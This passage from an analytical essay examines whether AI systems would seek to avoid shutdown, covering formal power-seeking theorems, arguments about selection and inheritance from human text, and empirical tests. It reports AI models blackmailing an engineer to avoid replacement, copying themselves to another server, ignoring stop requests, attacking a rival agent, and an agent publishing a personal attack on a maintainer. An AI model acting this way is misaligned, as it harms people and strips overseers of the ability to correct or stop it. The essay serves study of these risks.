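The assumptions are demanding. The agent must act optimally in a finite environment, and the shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the agent cannot observe everything in most real tasks. They expected their main conclusions to generalise, but only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Counting also gives every reshuffling equal weight, whereas designers try to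 choose good reward functions.

Turner later said that the 2019 debate had suffered from the lack of a formal framework. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that power-seeking is optimal, or that a system learns it, given the system's environment and our beliefs about its objective. He granted that Zador and LeCun were right to ask in their article why an objective chosen by people must reward power-seeking at all.

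Thorstad showed that the count depends heavily on how the model represents shutdown. In his "Dreamland" example, a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move around inside the network but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

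Thorstad also questioned how much we can learn about an actual agent by reshuffling its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. A trained AI's values aren't drawn at random either. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it gives Zador and LeCun much less support, because the agents in the proofs have no survival instinct and many of them still do best by avoiding shutdown.

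Even in these models, seeking power is not always the best policy. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time.

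### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices would be rational for her. He used a weak standard for convergence, which requires only that Sia, given *n* options, be more likely than 1/*n* to choose a particular one. With ten options, an act that she would choose 11% of the time meets this standard.

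Three biases met this standard: Sia tends to preserve her desires, to favour acts that leave less to chance, and to favour acts that give her more choices later. Gallow found no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources. If all she wants is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind would only delay the delivery. He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

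Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gave a stronger argument for survival as a subgoal. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than not. Tarsney acknowledged that this argument is somewhat idealised, since it assumes that an idle agent and a destroyed one lead to the same outcomes, whereas the agent might care about the difference. It also leaves out cases like Russell's, in which an agent has to give something up to protect itself.

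Most real choices close off some options while opening others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will probably do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second action lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth.

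An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless will choose the first action, because that guarantees a perfect outcome. An agent that values only one outcome will choose the second, because that raises its chance of success from a third to a half. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to predict its choice.

Tarsney thought the thesis would predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It may predict little about an agent with many powerful rivals, because seeking power would then be risky.

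### Can designers limit a machine's goals?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry returned to the evolutionary objection in a recent essay, *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, published on Substack and the website Human Progress. Evolved creatures pursue shifting goals that all trace back to reproduction, and nearly all of those goals require staying alive. Until recently, these creatures were the only goal-directed agents anyone knew. Boudry argued that people therefore project the same persistent goals onto machines, although designers can give a machine goals that are conditional and limited in time.

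His main example was a chess program, which will not resist someone switching it off just before it delivers checkmate. He attributed this to its narrow goal, which covers one game or even a single move. But an ordinary chess program also has no model of being switched off and no way to prevent it. It would not resist even if its goal were to win games for the next thousand years, so the example doesn't show that its limited goal makes it safe.

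Boudry suggested telling an AI to pursue its goal only while it is running, and subject to further instructions. The first condition might not help the coffee robot's designers. If the robot's score is the number of coffees it delivers while running, it can raise the score by running for longer. A deadline helps more, because it limits how long the robot has a reason to resist shutdown, but that reason remains until the coffee arrives. The designers can remove that reason only by ensuring that shutdown doesn't lower the score, or by making the robot plan over too short a period to take shutdown into account.

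He also proposed a rule that sets the reward to zero if the robot resists shutdown. If the rule works perfectly, the robot expects 0.9 from leaving the switch alone and zero from disabling it, so it complies. If the designers might fail to detect the resistance, the robot complies only when the chance of detection exceeds the chance of shutdown, here 10%. The rule doesn't deter a robot that is certain someone will switch it off before it delivers the coffee, because that robot expects zero even if it complies.

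Short-term goals may also be less useful to the people who build these systems. Tarsney points out that AI systems able to carry out complex plans on their own could replace human labour and have enormous economic value. In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but developers have since built language models into agents that make and revise plans. An agent that works on a project for weeks has to keep track of its goal through interruptions. This need not make it resist its operators, but it does mean the agent has a lasting goal, like the one in Russell's example.

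A reader of the Human Progress newsletter argued that a robot exploring the world without constant supervision would have to protect itself, or it would break. Boudry offered the counterexample of a drone programmed to find its target and blow itself up. The reader replied that the drone must still survive until it reaches its target.

Both had a point, because avoiding accidents is different from resisting one's operators. A delivery robot has to stay out of traffic, but it can do that and still accept an order to stop. Designers could try to build in this distinction by giving the robot a full score if an authorised person shuts it down and none if it collides with something. They would then have to stop the robot from provoking its operators into switching it off.

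In the same exchange, Boudry conceded that an AI capable of taking over the world would need long-term plans, stable dispositions and self-preservation. He accepted that people could build such a system, but denied that these traits would appear automatically as machines became more intelligent. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, thinks machines can acquire a will to survive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026).

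Other recent work questions whether current systems have the kind of goal the argument assumes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that instrumental convergence scenarios usually depict an AI as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. A language model instead selects its replies partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as conditional, since capability and goal-directedness make such subgoals useful only in some circumstances, and looks for evidence in how trained models behave.

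## Would selection or training on human text produce these subgoals?

Zador and LeCun assumed that natural selection plays no part in making AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputed this in 2023. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA. The members of a population must vary, some variants must leave more successors than others, and successors must resemble their predecessors.

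Hendrycks argued that AI development meets all three conditions. Many different systems exist, companies copy the successful ones and abandon the rest, and new systems reuse the designs and data of old ones. He expected commercial and military competition to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He also named self-preservation and power-seeking as possible cases of convergent evolution among AIs. People are more likely to keep a system they depend on heavily than one they find easy to switch off. The system doesn't need to want to survive or to work out, as the coffee robot does, that survival is useful.

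### Selection depends on who does the selecting

Suppose that 1% of a population of AI systems avoid shutdown. Developers always copy these into the next generation, but copy the others only 90% of the time. The ratio of avoiders to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each time, so after *n* generations it is

(1/99) × (1/0.9)ⁿ

This reaches 1 after about 44 generations, when half the population avoids shutdown.

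Suppose that developers also test the systems and discard a fraction *d* of the avoiders. They then copy 1 − *d* of the avoiders and still copy 90% of the others, so avoidance spreads if *d* is below 10% and declines if it is above 10%. If they discard 20%, the avoiders' share falls from a half back to 1% in about 39 generations. If they identify every avoider and keep only systems that accept shutdown, no avoiders remain after one generation.

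The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, base their reply to Hendrycks on this difference. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but regard these as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In typical biological evolution, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from their rivals. Most importantly, people decide which systems to develop and release.

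Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet breeders have made most of them docile by getting rid of aggressive ones. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory, but point out that it matters a great deal for predicting whether the resulting creatures will be selfish.

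They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe, since an army could breed deadly ones on purpose. They also don't think that market competition must favour dangerous products. Aviation became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded safety. AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand, but breeders also worked successfully for millennia without understanding genetics.

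A system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this explanation is circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. Their reply is fair against an argument that relies on selection alone, but Omohundro and Bostrom suggest that a system could come to value its survival as a means to some other goal. Boudry and Friederich leave that possibility outside the scope of their paper. If it happened, selection could then favour the systems that best hid this motive.

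### Imperfect breeders

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a more pessimistic analysis in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also argue that the comparison with domestication is flawed because farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may make deception easier.

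In the worked example, *d* would then change over time. A test that catches 20% of avoiders in one generation may catch fewer in the next, because only the avoiders that passed it left successors. Developers can also improve their tests, so the outcome depends on whether the tests or the avoiders improve faster.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, added that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders were in the same position. He also denied that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. He argued that the genes for false eyes on a moth's wings spread because the deception works, while a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools a user. That may be true of a single conversation, but developers choose between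 models partly by how users and testers respond to them.

Selection can also produce a trait that nobody chose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 language-model agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic. The agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each earned 100 units of currency for an answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced it. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for the market.

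Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged agents for the amount of text they produced and did not penalise errors. Agents that wrote less also calculated less reliably, so selection for writing less made them inaccurate. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed agents at random, to check whether rewording alone caused the changes. Accuracy in that version rose to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change, so rewording can't explain the fall.

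The experiment did not involve shutdown, but it suggests how well-meaning developers could select for a trait they don't want. If they select agents for finishing long tasks, they might also get agents that are reluctant to stop, provided the two traits are linked as brevity and inaccuracy were in the experiment.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision. Such systems would resemble domestic animals that have gone feral, and selection could favour those that resist control. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. However, Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its own file exactly does not evolve, because selection cannot act on identical copies. Models could introduce variation by training their successors, but Hintze found that large models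 cannot yet do this affordably.

### Inheritance from human writing

Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct cattle inherited from their wild ancestors, and they still struggle at slaughter. Language models have no wild ancestors, but they learn to predict human writing, and people write a great deal about wanting to stay alive.

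Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that imitation of human self-preservation explains the reported behaviour of language models better than the emergence of new drives. Estep compares the training text to a genome because it carries human values and habits into the model. Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive what their parents learned, is a closer parallel because the text also records culture and acquired knowledge.

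The result resembles homology (similarity by descent) more than convergence, although Estep does not call it homology. If ten models from different companies all resist shutdown, they may have learned to do so from much the same books and websites, in which case they are not ten independent pieces of evidence for convergence. Learning from human text also complicates Zador and LeCun's argument, because a machine that never went through natural selection can still pick up a survival instinct from the writings of humans, who evolved that way.

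### The blackmail scenario

The best-known evidence is a test Anthropic reported in May 2025, in which its model Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers had built the scenario to leave only two real options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and had prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Anthropic said the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when it had any.

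The company then tested 16 models from several developers and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It gave each model a harmless business goal at a fictional company, access to sensitive information and the ability to send email. The model then received messages that revealed a threat to it and offered an opportunity for blackmail. Fortune (2025) gave these rates for five of the models:

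| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The rates are for models of that time in a situation designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they do not show how often models misbehaved in ordinary use. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, later versions of Claude stopped blackmailing after Anthropic changed their training.

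Boudry, writing for Human Progress, attributed the blackmail to role-play. A language model is good at continuing a story, and the story it was given contained an affair, a deadline and colleagues lamenting the AI's coming end as if a friend were about to be executed. One would expect a model trained on many such stories to add the threat. He still thought role-play was reason enough to keep such a system away from one's email and bank account.

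Anthropic's own explanation also points to inheritance. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that the company mainly blamed internet text that depicts AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This differs from Estep's account, in which models imitate human beings. If Anthropic is right, some of the influence may come from writing about instrumental convergence, since predictions of self-preserving machines are also on the internet.

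The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real. This fits poorly with a simple role-play account, because models that were only role-playing might be expected to behave more dangerously when they thought the situation was fictional. But a model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects to be assessed, and a character in a story would also say that events were real.

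### Hinton's reading

Geoffrey Hinton interprets such behaviour as instrumental reasoning. In a July 2025 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, he described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He said the chatbot really didn't want anyone to shut it down. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that even if nobody gives a sufficiently intelligent agent the goal of surviving, "it will derive this goal" from its other goals.

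Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research, although Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4. Apollo's testers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy in the long term, at all costs, and had said that nothing else mattered. They planted a company email in which they explained that the chatbot's replacement would not pursue this goal and how the chatbot could copy itself.

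The chatbot's instructions concerned renewable energy, so the essay is not quite right to conclude that a human told it to care about being shut down. Hinton's argument predicts the step from that goal to self-copying. However, the testers had supplied the goal, the threat and the means, which left the model little to work out for itself. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that reasoned that it needed to survive from one that recognised a familiar story.

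The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that Hinton's argument is old and rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. A person asked for a cup of coffee does not start hoarding resources or making sure nobody can interfere. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence always leads to such behaviour, but it is weaker against systems instructed to pursue one goal at all costs, since people rarely pursue goals that way.

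The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further in the same essay, saying that an AI would care about survival only if it had something like a living body, which must constantly maintain itself or fall apart. Survival would then be its most basic concern, not a subgoal. He may be right about caring, but Omohundro and Bostrom predicted only behaviour.

### Newer models

Anthropic (2026) searched for similar misbehaviour in newer models from six developers, and also cited a case outside the laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains a programming library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Nobody had threatened the agent with shutdown, so self-preservation doesn't explain the attack. The agent may have been removing an obstacle to its task or imitating how slighted people behave online.

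Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used less theatrical conditions. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks and observed what a model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. They tested seven recent models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six different requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 trials.

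Together, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on which of the three sets of tasks they were given. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one set, while four models stayed at or below 1.1% on all three. Non-compliance was often much higher when the models couldn't verify the request. It reached 47.5% for Qwen on the same set and rose from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of this was reasonable caution, since outsiders could easily disrupt an agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop.

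When models gave reasons for carrying on, they often said that the task came first, that they had nearly finished or that the request looked suspicious. No named category was a wish to survive, though many responses gave no reason and some fell under "other". Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish what caused the behaviour. Even so, concern for an unfinished task fits the instrumental account better than it fits the idea that models copied a fear of death from people. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) cites other research that interprets shutdown avoidance as instrumental.

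Non-compliance was lowest on all three sets when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task. The instrumental account predicts this, because a cancelled task gives the agent no reason to continue. But this message also didn't mention terminating the agent, so a model with an inherited fear of shutdown would have had less to react to.

### Telling inheritance from reasoning

Researchers could test this better by telling a model that another system will finish its task equally well if the model is shut down, while keeping the threat and the rest of the wording the same. A model that values survival only as a means to finishing the task should then stop resisting, while one that imitates human self-preservation may continue.

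They could also vary the training text. One group of models would learn from ordinary human writing, and a matched group from writing without people or machines that try to preserve themselves. The two explanations make different predictions about when the models will resist shutdown:

| | Shutdown leaves the task undone | Another system will finish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human text | Both predict resistance | Only inheritance predicts resistance |
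| Text without self-preservation | Only instrumental reasoning predicts resistance | Neither predicts resistance |

The second row would be hard to produce because self-preservation appears in so much human writing that removing it might also remove much of what a model needs to learn about planning. Anthropic's retraining of Claude is not a substitute, because training a model to stop blackmailing people could suppress the behaviour whatever its origin.

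Changing the story in a prompt is easier than changing the training text, but the results are harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulated world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The drop is consistent with role-play, but an agent that reasons about consequences would also have less reason to fight if it is only losing a game. The percentages suggest only six trials per condition. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models never attacked, so learning from human text doesn't by itself make a model put its own survival first.

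Studying agents that have never learned from human text would rule out that text as the source of these subgoals. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a project in which populations of agents evolve in virtual environments with no objective except survival. If these agents come to protect themselves, selection could still be the cause. To isolate instrumental reasoning, researchers would need agents that were neither trained on human text nor selected for survival, and that had learned to plan towards various goals before encountering an off-switch for the first time.
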